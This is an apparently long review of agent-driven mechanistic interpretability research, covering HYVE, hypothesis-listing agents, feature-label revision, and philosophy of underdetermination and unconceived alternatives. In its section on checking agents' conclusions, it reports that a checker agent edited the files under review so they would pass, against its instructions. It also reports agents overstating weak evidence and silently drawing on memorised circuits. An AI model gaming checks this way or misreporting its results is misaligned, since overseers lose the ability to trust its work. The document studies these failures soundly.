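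### Where HYVE goes wrong

For 17 components, one of the researchers judged whether each hypothesis followed from what the agent had observed. With GPT-5.4, Claude and Gemini, the observations fully supported 16 of the 17 hypotheses. With Qwen, they fully supported only seven, mostly because Qwen added details it had no evidence for.

The agents did worse at planning tests. Two annotators scored the plans from 0 to 2, and the averages were 1.71 for GPT-5.4, 1.41 for Gemini, 1.24 for Claude and 0.71 for Qwen. GPT-5.4 often couldn't carry out its tests because almost half of its code failed. Many of the errors were ordinary programming mistakes, such as arrays of the wrong shape. Claude's code nearly always ran, but its plans more often missed part of the hypothesis. Khan and colleagues conclude that reliable validation is the main obstacle.

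The scores are weaker evidence for this than they appear. The rater judged only whether each hypothesis followed from the observations, not whether it was correct. The two ratings are also hard to compare, because one person rated the hypotheses, while each plan received the lower of two people's marks. The annotators agreed only moderately about which plans were sound.

Khan and colleagues also ran HYVE with one step missing. Without validation, the agent's first hypothesis became its answer:

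| Model | Description score, full HYVE | Without observation | Without validation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.59 | 0.52 | 0.53 |
| Qwen3-Coder 30B | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.24 |

Testing and revising raised the score by 0.07 at most, so the loop seldom turned a wrong description into a right one. Either the tests failed to expose wrong hypotheses, or the agent couldn't think of better ones after the tests refuted them, and these scores don't distinguish between the two. Observation helped about as much as validation did, and three of the four models identified fewer tasks without observation than without validation. Claude identified 75% of tasks with both steps, 57% without observation, and 65% without validation.

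The two kinds of failure can be connected, as they were for one attention head in the "x"-counting transformer. The head attends equally to all the positions so far and averages the signal that marks each "x". One agent's description had it attending mainly to the positions with an "x". A plan for testing the head was to ablate it and see whether the fractions came out wrong, which is expected under either description. Khan and colleagues classify this as an incomplete test. An agent that had written down "attends equally to every position" as a rival hypothesis would have had a reason to look for a better test, and comparing the attention weights would have been enough to distinguish the two.

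The choice of circuits also makes proposing hypotheses look easy. Each circuit began as a short program whose parts can each be described in a sentence, so the benchmark leaves out the networks Casper had in mind when he argued that proposing mechanisms is the hard part. HYVE's results support the view that testing is the bottleneck for capable models on small algorithmic circuits, but even there a better first hypothesis would have helped. Coding errors are also the easiest of these failures to fix, and Khan and colleagues expect better helper functions to prevent many of them. If so, the quality of the hypotheses will matter more.

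### Three-number addition in Llama 3

Khan and colleagues also tried HYVE on a circuit in Llama 3 8B, an ordinary language model. The circuit adds three numbers in prompts of the form "A+B+C=". Of the ten components they chose, five were attention heads that carry the numbers to the end of the prompt, where the model produces the answer. They included four others to mislead the agent. The outputs of these four point towards the right answer when translated into vocabulary, but ablating them hardly affects accuracy.

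Claude described eight of the ten components correctly and two partly correctly. GPT-5.4 got six right, three partly right and one wrong. Gemini, which had the highest description score on the small circuits, got one right, two partly right and seven wrong. It often treated a signal that correlated with the answer as a cause of it. Ten components from one circuit are too few to rank the models, but the reversal shows that a good score on the benchmark may not carry over to an ordinary network.

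The case also includes a good example of revision. One head attended mostly to the third number, so Claude proposed that it was one of the main heads carrying that number. Ablating it didn't reduce accuracy, which refuted the hypothesis. Claude then proposed that the head was a backup, needed only when two other heads that carry the third number were missing. Ablating the head did reduce accuracy when those two were also removed. In the researchers' version of this test, accuracy fell from 41% to 12%. HYVE's notes include the components it has already explained, which probably made the second hypothesis easier to find.

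### An agent that lists several hypotheses

The agent in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to Chamberlin's method of multiple working hypotheses. After each set of results, Claude Opus 4.1 has to state three to five hypotheses that could explain everything seen so far (its written instructions allow two). It then designs experiments to find the most plausible one. It can inspect attention patterns, patch activations, translate a component's output into vocabulary, and write its own prompts. It stops when it considers one hypothesis established.

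The researchers gave the agent six circuits that people had already analysed in published work, with 8 to 64 components each. Two carry out the task about Mary and John, one in GPT-2 small and one in a small Pythia model. The other four predict a year later than a given one, complete acronyms, recall the colour of an object, and track which box an object is in. The agent made 6,382 tool calls, averaging 14.2 calls and 4.5 rounds each time it analysed a component.

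GPT-5 then matched each of the agent's explanations to one of the roles in the original paper, choosing from two to seven options. In the circuit for years, for example, one role belongs to all the attention heads and the other to all the MLP layers, so even a rough description would probably match the right one.

For comparison, Haklay and colleagues gave the same model a fixed set of results from the same tools and asked it to explain each component in a single pass. This one-shot system did about as well as the agent. Both came fairly close to the published explanations but usually didn't match them fully.

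Haklay and colleagues still see an advantage in the agent's process, which a score for final answers doesn't measure. In the task about Mary and John, the agent tried verbs other than "gave" and replaced the people with a company and a client to see whether a head responds only to people. Another measure, which doesn't require a published answer, might have shown any gain in accuracy from these experiments. The researchers reasoned that swapping the weights of two heads with the same function should hardly change the model's output, so they scored each system by whether it had grouped interchangeable heads together. On average, the agent's groupings scored higher for two circuits and the one-shot system's for three.

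A closer look at one list of candidates suggests a reason. When the agent studied one of the three name mover heads in GPT-2 small, its first five hypotheses were:

- the head finds the person who isn't giving, after a verb of giving
- it finds whoever isn't acting, whatever the verb
- it follows the first person named in "X and Y", if that person isn't the subject
- it attends to names at certain positions early in the text
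- it combines the meaning of "giving" with the grammar of phrases ending in "to"

These five hypotheses are testable and distinct, but all of them are about how the head picks a name. None allows for Wang and colleagues' account, in which earlier heads do most of the picking and the name mover copies the result. The agent eventually concluded that the head identifies human recipients in social situations and doesn't carry the identity of particular names. The second conclusion is hard to reconcile with Wang and colleagues' evidence of copying. Listing several hypotheses can therefore leave an assumption untested if they all share it.

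### Memory, guessing and doubtful answers

Another drawback of testing agents on published circuits is that the model may have read about them. Haklay and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.1 what it knew about the Mary and John circuit. Without running any experiments, it described the kinds of head involved and listed their positions in GPT-2 small. GPT-5, which judged the explanations, also recalled much of the circuit. During the analysis, Claude hadn't mentioned recognizing the task and had mostly avoided the original paper's terms, so someone reading its work could easily have missed that it knew the circuit. Still, neither system reproduced the published roles perfectly.

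To find out whether the systems relied on memory or on evidence, Haklay and colleagues corrupted the results of the experiments before the model saw them:

shown result = (1 − *α*) × real result + *α* × shuffled result

The model receives the real results when *α* is 0 and only shuffled ones when *α* is 1. Both systems got much worse once *α* rose above 0.7. Shuffling wouldn't affect a system that worked purely from memory, so memory alone can't explain their performance.

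Below that level, their performance hardly changed, which is harder to interpret. They may have relied on memory, but the real pattern may also have been visible through the noise. Suppose a head puts 0.8 of its attention on the right name. When *α* is 0.6, at least 0.32 remains on that name. The shuffled copy adds a larger peak of 0.48, but if that peak lands on a different word in each prompt, the right name still stands out across ten prompts.

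A model can also guess the answer without having memorized it. Claude repeatedly denied recognizing the circuit that tracks objects in boxes, but it still suggested an algorithm much like the published one. Haklay and colleagues point out that only a few behaviours are well documented, so there are few plausible hypotheses to choose from. An agent that does well on these circuits may therefore do much worse on a component unlike any in the literature. Khan and colleagues left the Mary and John task out of their benchmark to avoid this problem, and the analysis behind their Llama case was published after the models' reported training cutoff.

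The published answers can be wrong as well. Earlier researchers had called one head in the Pythia circuit a "previous-token" head, one that attends to the token just before the current one, but the agent's experiments didn't consistently show this. Haklay and colleagues checked the head on 150 ordinary texts and found that the previous token received the most attention in only 42% of cases. That is too often to be an accident, but it means the label doesn't fully describe the head. Scoring an agent against such a label could penalize it for being more accurate than the original researchers. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar case, in which two peer-reviewed papers gave conflicting explanations of one mechanism and a third paper found both partly correct.

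### Revising and ranking feature labels

In *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026) had an agent improve the labels of sparse autoencoder features. The agent starts with a one-shot label based on the text that activates the feature most. It then writes 12 prompts that should activate the feature and 12 similar ones that shouldn't, and runs them through the network. It gives the label seven scores, including how well a language model can pick out activating text using the label and how much the average activation differs between the two sets of prompts. The agent looks at where the label scored worst and writes a new version. After up to four revisions, it orders all the versions by their average rank across the seven scores.

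Marin-Llobet and Ferrando's win rates are little evidence that revising the labels improved them. A revised label came first for 64% of features with GPT-4o mini, 79% with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 83% with Claude Sonnet 4, which they regard as a consistent improvement over the one-shot label. But four of the five candidates are revisions, so a random ranking would put a revision first 80% of the time. The results for the two stronger models are about what chance would produce, and with GPT-4o mini the original label did better than chance. If the agent stopped early on some features, fewer revisions competed and the chance figure would be somewhat lower, but not by enough to change this conclusion.

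Individual cases are more encouraging. One feature's one-shot label described expressions of knowledge and understanding, particularly in technology and troubleshooting. All the revised labels included the fact that the text was informal French, which the original label omitted. However, they all kept the technology theme, much as Wason's students kept their first idea as part of later rules. Testing the feature on informal French about cooking or football would show whether the theme belongs in the label.

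The four revisions were also nearly the same hypothesis in different words, yet their scores differed widely. One described French colloquial expressions in informal discussions of technology and troubleshooting, and the prompts written to fit it activated the feature 2.24 standard deviations more than the control prompts did. Another described informal French syntax and colloquial phrases in discussions of the same subjects, and its prompts activated the feature 0.72 standard deviations less than the controls did. Since the two labels are so similar, the difference must come mainly from the prompts the agent happened to write. With so few prompts, ranking hypotheses by score can easily lead to rejecting a good one and keeping a worse one.

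For a second feature, the leading candidates were "coding snippets and equations" and "terms related to medical research and methodologies". Neither was clearly better, so the agent reported the feature as polysemantic. The coding label came from FeatureFinder, a separate part of the system that compares groups of prompts to find features much more active on one group than on the rest. The revisions were all about scientific terms. This is a single case, but it fits the idea that a new starting point is more likely than another revision to produce a real competing hypothesis.

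The groups of prompts also limit what FeatureFinder can find. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando ran it on one of the sparse Python models that Gao and colleagues had studied, using groups of prompts for different kinds of code. It found two of the four neurons that Gao and colleagues had linked by hand to quotation marks. It missed the one that responds to both single and double quotation marks, because the groups were set up to contrast the two.

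### Checking what agents conclude

An agent also has to give up a hypothesis when the evidence goes against it. *The Story is Not the Science* (Bai, Baumgartner et al., 2026) looks for failures to do this with MechEvalAgent, which checks interpretability research by rerunning its code and comparing the results with the written claims. The paper applies it to 30 projects: ten in which an agent tried to replicate a published finding, ten in which an agent worked on an open question, and ten written by people.

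In one replication of the Mary and John circuit, the agent concluded that its results strongly supported the hypothesis. But its own output showed that the circuit alone retained −4.2% of the model's preference for the right name, so the circuit slightly favored the wrong one. Bai and colleagues suspect that the agent was repeating a conclusion it remembered from published work. Memory is less likely to explain an error in one of the open-ended projects, where an agent claimed to have found the circuit that handles unanswerable questions. Ablating that circuit had only 0.73 times the effect of ablating randomly chosen components. In 23% of the 30 projects, the agent drew a conclusion without enough justification.

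Human judges found 87 failures in the same projects. MechEvalAgent found 67 of these and another 51 that the judges did not. Some of the 51 may be false alarms, because a project failed a check if it failed in any of three runs. The judges rated the system's assessments above 4.7 out of 5 on average, but they were three of the study's authors, and only one judged each project. When Bai and colleagues stopped the system from running code, its agreement with the judges fell from above 80% to about 45%, so reading an agent's report is a poor substitute for repeating its experiments.

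The checker was similarly biased towards favourable results. In early runs, it sometimes edited the files it was checking so that they would pass, although its instructions forbade this. People also caught errors that it missed. In one project on multilingual prompts, for example, an agent reported a neuron's effect on translation as its effect on the whole task.

### Whether more candidates per round help

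None of these studies varies only the number of hypotheses an agent considers at once. HYVE proposes one hypothesis and Haklay and colleagues' agent proposes up to five, but the two systems also use different models, tools, circuits and scores. The one-shot system that Haklay and colleagues used for comparison didn't list rival hypotheses, but it also couldn't choose experiments or revise its answer. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando compare several candidates, most of which the agent wrote one after another by revising the same label.

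The closest evidence is from one-pass labelling. Choi and colleagues found that the best label's score rose with the number of labels, but more and more slowly. Their explainer didn't design experiments, so the result doesn't show whether listing rival hypotheses leads an agent to better tests, which is the main reason to list them. These studies therefore leave open whether an agent that lists five hypotheses does better than one that proposes only the most plausible hypothesis and tests it.

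Khan and colleagues used circuits whose components have known roles, so researchers could use the same circuits to test whether asking an agent for more hypotheses helps. They could keep the model, the tools and the total number of experiments the same, and ask for one, three or five hypotheses per round. They would record whether the true role was ever on the list and whether the agent finally chose it. If longer lists included the true role more often but the final answers were no better, the agent's tests would be the limiting factor. If longer lists did not include it more often, the extra candidates would probably be rewordings, like the four labels about informal French.

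## When several hypotheses fit, or the true one was never listed

In the worked example about the city neuron, the result for Chicago raised the probability of "capital cities" from 0.20 to 0.69. "Cities outside the United States" fits the results just as well, but nobody had listed it. If it had been a sixth candidate and all six had started with equal probability, the same result would have left the two hypotheses tied at 0.41.

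Philosophers call this underdetermination, meaning that the evidence isn't enough to settle which hypothesis to believe.

### Failed predictions and successful ones

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory*, by the philosopher Kyle Stanford, distinguishes two kinds of underdetermination. Pierre Duhem, a French physicist working around 1900, described the kind that arises when a prediction fails. He pointed out that a hypothesis yields predictions only when combined with assumptions about instruments, surroundings and other causes. A failed prediction therefore shows that something in the combination is wrong, but not which part.

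Astronomers faced this problem twice in the 19th century. When Uranus didn't move as Newton's theory predicted, they kept the theory and gave up the assumption that there were only seven planets, which led them to Neptune in 1846. When Mercury's orbit also departed from the predictions, they again kept the theory and proposed a planet near the sun, called Vulcan. Vulcan didn't exist, and nobody explained the orbit satisfactorily until Einstein did with general relativity.

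Ablation experiments can fail in the same ambiguous way. When removing GPT-2 small's name mover heads had surprisingly little effect, Wang and colleagues kept their hypothesis about those heads and dropped the assumption that the other components would behave as before. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) lists compensation by other components, which some researchers call the hydra effect, among the general problems with ablation. But a researcher who blames every failed ablation on an undiscovered backup may be positing something that doesn't exist, as astronomers did with the planet Vulcan.

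The other kind, contrastive underdetermination, arises even when predictions succeed, because a different hypothesis may have predicted the same results. John Stuart Mill warned in the 19th century that two conflicting hypotheses can both account for the known facts, and that there may be a thousand more that our minds aren't able to think of.

Duhem made a similar point about an experiment on light. The particle theory predicted that light would travel faster in water than in air, and the wave theory predicted the opposite. The physicist Léon Foucault found that light travels faster in air. Duhem argued that even if this result had refuted the particle theory, it wouldn't have proved the wave theory, because light might be something else.

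"Capital cities" and "cities outside the United States" are rivals of this kind, but a test on Munich would separate them. Two hypotheses would be tied permanently if they predicted the same result for every possible observation. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen took an example from Newton, whose laws make the same predictions whether the universe as a whole is at rest or moving at a constant velocity.

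Larry Laudan and Jarrett Leplin replied in 1991 that nobody can be sure such a tie will last, because new instruments make new things observable. They added that one of two tied theories can have more support if it follows from a wider theory with its own evidence. For example, if later components matched countries with their capitals, this would favour the "capital cities" hypothesis even if no test of the neuron alone did. The usual answer is that a tie is an obstacle while it lasts, and that another rival may turn up once researchers break it.

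### The best of a bad lot

People often reason by inference to the best explanation, which means comparing the available explanations and accepting the best one. In *Laws and Symmetry* (1989), van Fraassen objected that the accepted explanation may be only the best of a bad lot. Even a careful comparison can't find the true explanation if it isn't among those compared.

Dellsén's *Reactionary Responses to the Bad Lot Objection* gives the example of someone who hears scratching and little feet in the wall and finds that their cheese has disappeared. They consider only three explanations: an elaborate prank, a hallucination combined with memory loss, and cheese that has come to life. The prank is the best of the three, but they have no good reason to believe it because they haven't considered a mouse. Automated labelling has the same problem when the system keeps the highest-scoring label but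 the explainer never generated the right one.

Peter Lipton, who defended this kind of inference, replied that we can always compare a hypothesis with its own negation. One of the two must be true, so the list can't be a bad lot. Dellsén answers with the case of someone who comes home to a broken lock and missing valuables. "Someone broke in" explains what they see, but "nobody broke in" explains nothing. The first would win automatically, as would any other potential explanation compared with its negation. Lipton also suggested comparing the negation with a more specific version of the hypothesis, such as a break-in at a particular time, but Dellsén points out that this comparison is no easier.

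Lipton's other reply starts from van Fraassen's concession that scientists can rank hypotheses reliably. Lipton argued that they could do this only if their background theories were mostly true, since false ones would distort the ranking. Scientists arrived at those theories by thinking of hypotheses and ranking them, so he concluded that they must be good at thinking of true ones.

Dellsén replies that "ranking reliably" can mean ranking theories by the evidence or by how close they are to the truth. Scientists can reliably rank theories by the evidence even when their background theories are false, because evidence can mislead. Geologists, for instance, once had good evidence for ranking fixed continents above continental drift, although drift was closer to the truth. They couldn't reliably rank theories by closeness to the truth, and van Fraassen never granted that scientists can.

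Even if Lipton's argument worked for a mature science, it would give interpretability researchers little reassurance, because their field has few well-tested background theories. Familiar ideas from elsewhere, such as how people add numbers, can mislead them.

### Filtering the candidates

Lipton also described how scientists reduce countless possible explanations to a short list. Mohammadian illustrates this with Lipton's favourite case, in which the doctor Ignaz Semmelweis asked why childbed fever killed more mothers in one maternity ward of a Vienna hospital than in another.

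The contrast between the wards ruled out diet and a general epidemic, which would have affected both. Background beliefs ruled out other explanations, as they would an astrological cause. Semmelweis then tested the remaining hypotheses by experiment. Changing the position in which women gave birth made no difference, but when medical students disinfected their hands after autopsies, the death rate fell to that of the other ward. If several explanations had survived the experiments, Lipton would have ranked them by qualities such as simplicity and scope.

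The city neuron's different responses to Paris and Chicago are a contrast of this kind. But as Mohammadian points out, filtering hypotheses doesn't generate new ones. "Cities outside the United States" would have passed the filter easily if anyone had proposed it. Semmelweis also searched less thoroughly than philosophers often suggest, sometimes ignoring explanations available to him.

### Dismissing the objection or changing the rule

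Schupbach (2014), in *Is the Bad Lot Objection Just Misguided?*, argues that van Fraassen faults a form of inference for the inputs people give it. A valid argument can also reach a false conclusion from false premises, and nobody considers this a defect of logic.

Dellsén answers that all the premises are true in the mouse case. There was scratching, the cheese did disappear, and the prank was the best of the three explanations considered. The second premise mentions false hypotheses but doesn't assert them. The argument therefore goes from true premises to an improbable conclusion, which a valid argument can't do.

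Schupbach could avoid this result by judging the inference only in cases where the list contains a true hypothesis. Dellsén objects that a plainly bad argument would also meet this standard, namely that the last of several proposed hypotheses is true because the others have turned out false. A researcher using Platt's method of exclusion is in much the same position when one candidate remains, and whether they should believe it depends on how good the list was.

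Dellsén's criticisms work against these attempts to dismiss the objection, but not against attempts to improve the rule of inference. Alan Musgrave proposed one such improvement in 1988, requiring the best explanation to also be good enough in its own right. Dellsén complains that nobody has worked out what "good enough" means. Interpretability researchers can partly answer this by measuring how much of a component's behaviour a hypothesis predicts. A low score can show that an explanation isn't good enough even without a rival to compare it with. But the "capital cities" hypothesis may be wrong even though it predicts every result in the example so far.

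In *There Are No Bad Lots, Only Bad Formulations*, Davey (2024) would require people to have certain justified beliefs about all the easily available explanations before inferring anything. He claims that bad lots then don't arise. His rule would stop someone from concluding that a prankster took the cheese, since a mouse is easy to think of. It would also require a researcher to look for rival explanations before accepting a label, but it offers less protection when the true mechanism is hard to think of.

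Dellsén, partly following Peirce, prefers a weaker conclusion, that we should adopt the best available explanation as a working hypothesis, which doesn't require believing it. The objection that the true hypothesis may never have been listed doesn't undermine this conclusion, because nobody can investigate a hypothesis they haven't thought of.

### Kyle Stanford's unconceived alternatives

Van Fraassen's objection shows that the true explanation could be missing from the candidates scientists consider. Kyle Stanford argues from the history of science that it often has been. In *Refusing the Devil's Bargain* (2001), he noted that philosophers had found few convincing pairs of theories that no possible evidence could separate. He thought such pairs weren't needed to undermine confidence in a theory. It would be enough if, whenever scientists considered whether to believe a theory, there was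 probably an alternative that fit the existing evidence equally well.

Stanford developed the historical argument in *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006), which Votsis summarizes in a review. Past scientists repeatedly failed to think of alternatives that the evidence of their time supported and that later scientists adopted. Stanford infers that today's theories probably have unconceived alternatives too, and calls this the new induction. The search for Vulcan, a planet proposed to explain Mercury's orbit, fits the pattern. Astronomers could choose between Newton's theory with or without the extra planet, but general relativity wasn't among their options.

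Ruhmkorff, in *Some Difficulties for the Problem of Unconceived Alternatives*, discusses the objection that individuals may fail to think of an alternative that science as a whole would find. He rejects two replies to this objection. He also argues that Stanford hasn't given evidence that current and future theories are likely to have plausible unconceived alternatives.

This objection is less reassuring for interpretability, because a whole scientific community rarely examines any one neuron. When Choi and colleagues labelled the neurons of a Llama model, nearly all the candidate labels came from one explainer, so if it didn't generate the right label, there was usually no other source for it.

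The remedy depends on why nobody thought of the alternative. In *Conceiving the Inconceivable*, Buonocore, Margoni and Pero (2023) distinguish conceivable alternatives, which scientists of a given time could have thought of but didn't, from inconceivable ones, which they couldn't have. "Cities outside the United States" is conceivable, and a second researcher or a different explainer might well have proposed it, but neither would help if the right hypothesis required a concept that nobody could form.

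### Giving "something else" a probability

A researcher can allow for missing hypotheses by adding a catch-all, the statement that none of the listed hypotheses is true. Suppose they give it a starting probability of 0.20 and divide the remaining 0.80 equally, so that each of the five listed hypotheses gets 0.16. They also need the probability that the neuron would not activate on Chicago if the catch-all were true. Having nothing to base this on, they choose 0.5. The probability of "capital cities" after the Chicago test is then

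(0.9 × 0.16) / (0.9 × 0.16 + 4 × 0.1 × 0.16 + 0.5 × 0.20) = 0.144 / 0.308 ≈ 0.47

This is well below the earlier 0.69. The catch-all rises from 0.20 to 0.32, and the other four hypotheses fall to about 0.05 each.

The figure of 0.5 is hard to justify, because "something else" doesn't predict anything about Chicago. The probability it gives to a result *r* is an average over all the unlisted hypotheses *Uⱼ*, weighted by how likely each would be if none of the listed ones were true:

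P(*r* | catch-all) = Σ P(*r* | *Uⱼ*) P(*Uⱼ* | catch-all)

"Cities outside the United States" would give the Chicago result a probability of 0.9, while "cities with more than a million people" would give it 0.1. If the weighted average across all the unlisted hypotheses were 0.9, the probability of "capital cities" would be 0.37, and if it were 0.1, the probability would be 0.63. Calculating that average requires listing all those hypotheses and their weights, and someone who could do that wouldn't need a catch-all. Lipton's proposal to compare a hypothesis with its negation has the same problem.

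Using 0.5 for every later test leads to a worse mistake. Suppose the researcher tries five more European capitals in travel guides, and the neuron activates on all of them. Every listed hypothesis gave each activation a probability of 0.9, so the catch-all's probability would fall from 0.32 to about 0.02. But the unlisted hypothesis "cities outside the United States" also predicted all five activations, so they are not evidence against it. The 0.5 is an average over the unlisted hypotheses, and it has to be updated after each result because the hypotheses that fit the results make up a growing share of the catch-all.

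*Unconceived alternatives and the cathedral problem*, also by Ruhmkorff, considers how to adjust probabilities when somebody thinks of a new hypothesis. They can take its probability from the catch-all's share or reset all the starting probabilities. Either way, discovering one missing hypothesis gives no reason to think there are no more. If Stanford is right, it may even be a reason to raise the catch-all's probability, since it is further evidence that people overlook plausible alternatives. A researcher is therefore probably better off using the catch-all to limit their confidence in the leading hypothesis than mechanically updating the catch-all's probability after every test.

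### Thousands of explanations for one small network

The city neuron is an invented example with only a few results, so stricter tests might remove the ambiguity. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) checked this on networks small enough for a computer to search through the possible explanations. One network had two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each, and one output. It computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of the two inputs is 1.

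Méloux and colleagues followed the two main approaches that researchers use. In the first, a researcher finds a circuit and then interprets it. They ran every possible circuit in the network with all the other neurons and connections removed, and found 85 that still gave the right answer every time.

For each circuit, they then looked for ways to interpret every neuron as a logic gate. Suppose a neuron's activation is 0.1 when neither input is 1, 0.5 when one of them is, and 0.9 when both are. The neuron is an OR gate if activations above 0.3 count as "on", but an AND gate if the threshold is 0.7. Either choice must also allow a consistent interpretation of the neurons in the next layer. On average, 536 complete interpretations per circuit met this requirement, or about 45,500 in total.

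In the second approach, a researcher starts with an algorithm and looks for it in the network. XOR, for example, can be computed as "A or B, but not both" or as "A without B, or B without A". Méloux and colleagues counted 56 algorithms of limited depth that compute it.

The usual test is a form of activation patching. Suppose a researcher hypothesizes that a certain neuron holds the value of "A or B" in the first of these algorithms. For the input (0, 0), that value and the final answer are both 0. The researcher replaces the neuron's activation with its activation on (1, 0), where "A or B" is 1. With this change, the algorithm's answer is 1, so if the hypothesis is right, the network's output should change to 1 too. The proportion of such replacements for which the network and the algorithm agree is called interchange intervention accuracy.

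Méloux and colleagues tried only two algorithms on this network, and both achieved perfect accuracy. The two algorithms' intermediate values could be matched to the network's neurons in a combined 159 ways.

As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 for the first approach and from 8 to 3,700 for the second. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation, and fewer than 2% had exactly one match with an algorithm. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, though the trend was clear only up to four gates. Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones. They couldn't search all of it, but its last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

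These totals exaggerate how much the explanations disagree. Méloux and colleagues count two explanations as incompatible even if they propose the same algorithm in different neurons, and many of the 45,500 interpretations may differ by only one gate. XOR also has only four basic inputs, so explanations have few chances to make different predictions. But the search missed some explanations, including those in which several neurons together represent one gate.

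The result for the two algorithms is more troubling because they describe different computations, yet both passed a demanding causal test perfectly. A researcher who had thought of only one would have found a perfect match and seen no reason to look for another.

Preferring the simplest explanation wouldn't settle which hypothesis to accept. Méloux and colleagues ask whether it would make sense to reject an explanation because it has one more node than an entirely different one. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes two explanations that are equally simple because they are mirror images of each other.

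### Why a longer list can produce false discoveries

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its title from a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. Using a standard analysis, they found parts of its brain that seemed to respond, because the test covered so many small regions that some passed by chance. The paper includes a similar demonstration with a version of BERT that had random weights and so had learned nothing. Some of its activations still correlated with whether film reviews were positive or negative. A standard correction for the number of tests would remove such weak correlations.

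The paper argues that the chance of finding a false explanation that happens to fit grows with the number and complexity of the hypotheses considered. A long list therefore has a drawback as well as a benefit. If a false label has a 5% chance of passing a test by luck, the chance that at least one of 25 independent false labels passes is 1 − 0.95²⁵, or about 72%. Labels from one explainer tend to resemble one another, so the real figure would usually be lower.

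Testing the surviving labels on new inputs of the same kind removes most of those that passed by luck, but not those that make the same predictions as the true label on such inputs.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends different remedies for different sources of ambiguity. A method that only looks for patterns in activations may allow too many explanations, and restricting them helps. If the network contains several mechanisms that can each produce the behaviour alone, researchers need more targeted interventions. Where several explanations still fit, they should report all of them instead of picking one. The paper doesn't apply these standards to exploratory work meant to generate hypotheses. A long list of hypotheses is therefore harmless as a source of ideas, provided that researchers don't report those that still fit as findings without further checks.

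Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, draw similar conclusions from the theory of causal inference. They use the term "equivalence class" for a set of hypotheses that the available tests can't distinguish. For example, looking at an iron filing and weighing it can't show whether it is magnetized, so finding out requires something like a magnet.

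Sparse autoencoders have a related problem. Let *r* be the step that turns an activation vector *x* into features and *q* the step that turns the features back into *x*. For any reversible way *m* of mixing the features together,

*q*(*m*(*m*⁻¹(*r*(*x*)))) = *q*(*r*(*x*))

An autoencoder that uses the mixed features *m*⁻¹(*r*(*x*)) can therefore reconstruct *x* just as well. One solution might have separate features for speech and music, while another has two features that each combine them. Requiring most features to be inactive rules out many mixtures, but Joshi and colleagues point out that it doesn't guarantee a unique solution.

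A pilot study of 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers found that readers could interpret about half of them as saying more than the evidence supported. For instance, researchers may call something "the circuit" for a behaviour after showing that intervening on it changes the behaviour, but this doesn't rule out another circuit that could also produce it. The study judged claims largely by verbs such as "encodes", which some researchers may use loosely.

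### Whether researchers need a single explanation

Physicists can describe the same motion with Lagrangian or Hamiltonian mechanics. Méloux and colleagues note that these start from different basic entities but make identical predictions. They suggest that researchers who only want to predict or control a network might likewise accept several explanations. Someone who wants to know whether the city neuron will activate on Rome can use either "capital cities" or "cities outside the United States".

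Joshi and colleagues reply that good performance on a practical task supports wider conclusions only if it rules out explanations that would work on that task but fail elsewhere. Their example is classifiers built on sparse autoencoder features, which failed when the data changed. The two labels for the city neuron lead to different predictions when a text mentions Munich, which is a city but not a capital. If someone suppressed the neuron to stop a model from naming capitals, the wrong label could lead them to overlook the effect on other cities.

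How much ambiguity is acceptable depends on the use. Joshi and colleagues suggest that more is acceptable for sorting texts into two classes than for editing a particular piece of knowledge, which requires identifying individual elements of the representation.

Another reply is that networks are unusually easy to experiment on. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, point out that researchers can observe every activation exactly, repeat any experiment perfectly and intervene at any point, whereas astronomers couldn't move Mercury to test a hypothesis. This lends some support to Laudan and Leplin's argument, because a better test may distinguish two explanations that today's tests can't.

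Méloux and colleagues had the same access, however, and still found two algorithms that passed perfectly. Ayonrinde and Jaburi believe that a network has a single ideal explanation, and that a good account should match the network's intermediate activations layer by layer as well as its outputs. A standard like this might eliminate many of the 85 circuits, which only had to give the right answers. But researchers can only use their access to a network to test the rival hypotheses that someone proposes, not to learn which ones are missing.

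The results might also not carry over to large language models. Méloux and colleagues accept this, but think that anyone who expects the problem to disappear should explain why. Language models are far larger than the networks they tested, which should increase the number of explanations, but they also learn far more tasks, which should reduce it. The experiments used at most six logic gates, so they can't show which effect would be stronger.

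### Concepts that people may be unable to understand

A person or language model can list the right hypothesis only if someone can formulate it, and researchers can use it to understand the network only if people can grasp it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call the assumption that people can grasp the right hypothesis the principle of explanatory optimism. In its strong form, people can understand everything important for the behaviour of a network that has learned to generalize, given enough time, good explanations and suitable tools. In its weak form, they can understand most of it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi present both forms as conjectures, don't argue that either is true, and leave others to define exactly which systems the principle covers and what counts as "most".

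The principle would be false if networks relied heavily on alien concepts, meaning concepts that people couldn't understand even with the best explanation. An unfamiliar concept isn't necessarily alien. Researchers didn't expect a network to add numbers by combining waves, but they could explain the method once they had found it.

If even the weak form is false, adding more candidates won't help with much of what networks do, because people won't be able to understand the right explanation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi think mechanistic interpretability would then face insurmountable obstacles, and that researchers who hope to use it for AI safety should consider other approaches. People could still measure what happens when they suppress a component, even without knowing what the component represents. If the principle is true, there are correct explanations that people can understand, but people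 still have to think of them.

Experiments are unlikely to show directly that a component uses an alien concept. If every label scores badly, the concept may be alien, the right label may be missing from the list, or the component may have no distinct function. Finding a label that works would show that the concept isn't alien, but all three explanations would remain possible even after a hundred labels had failed.
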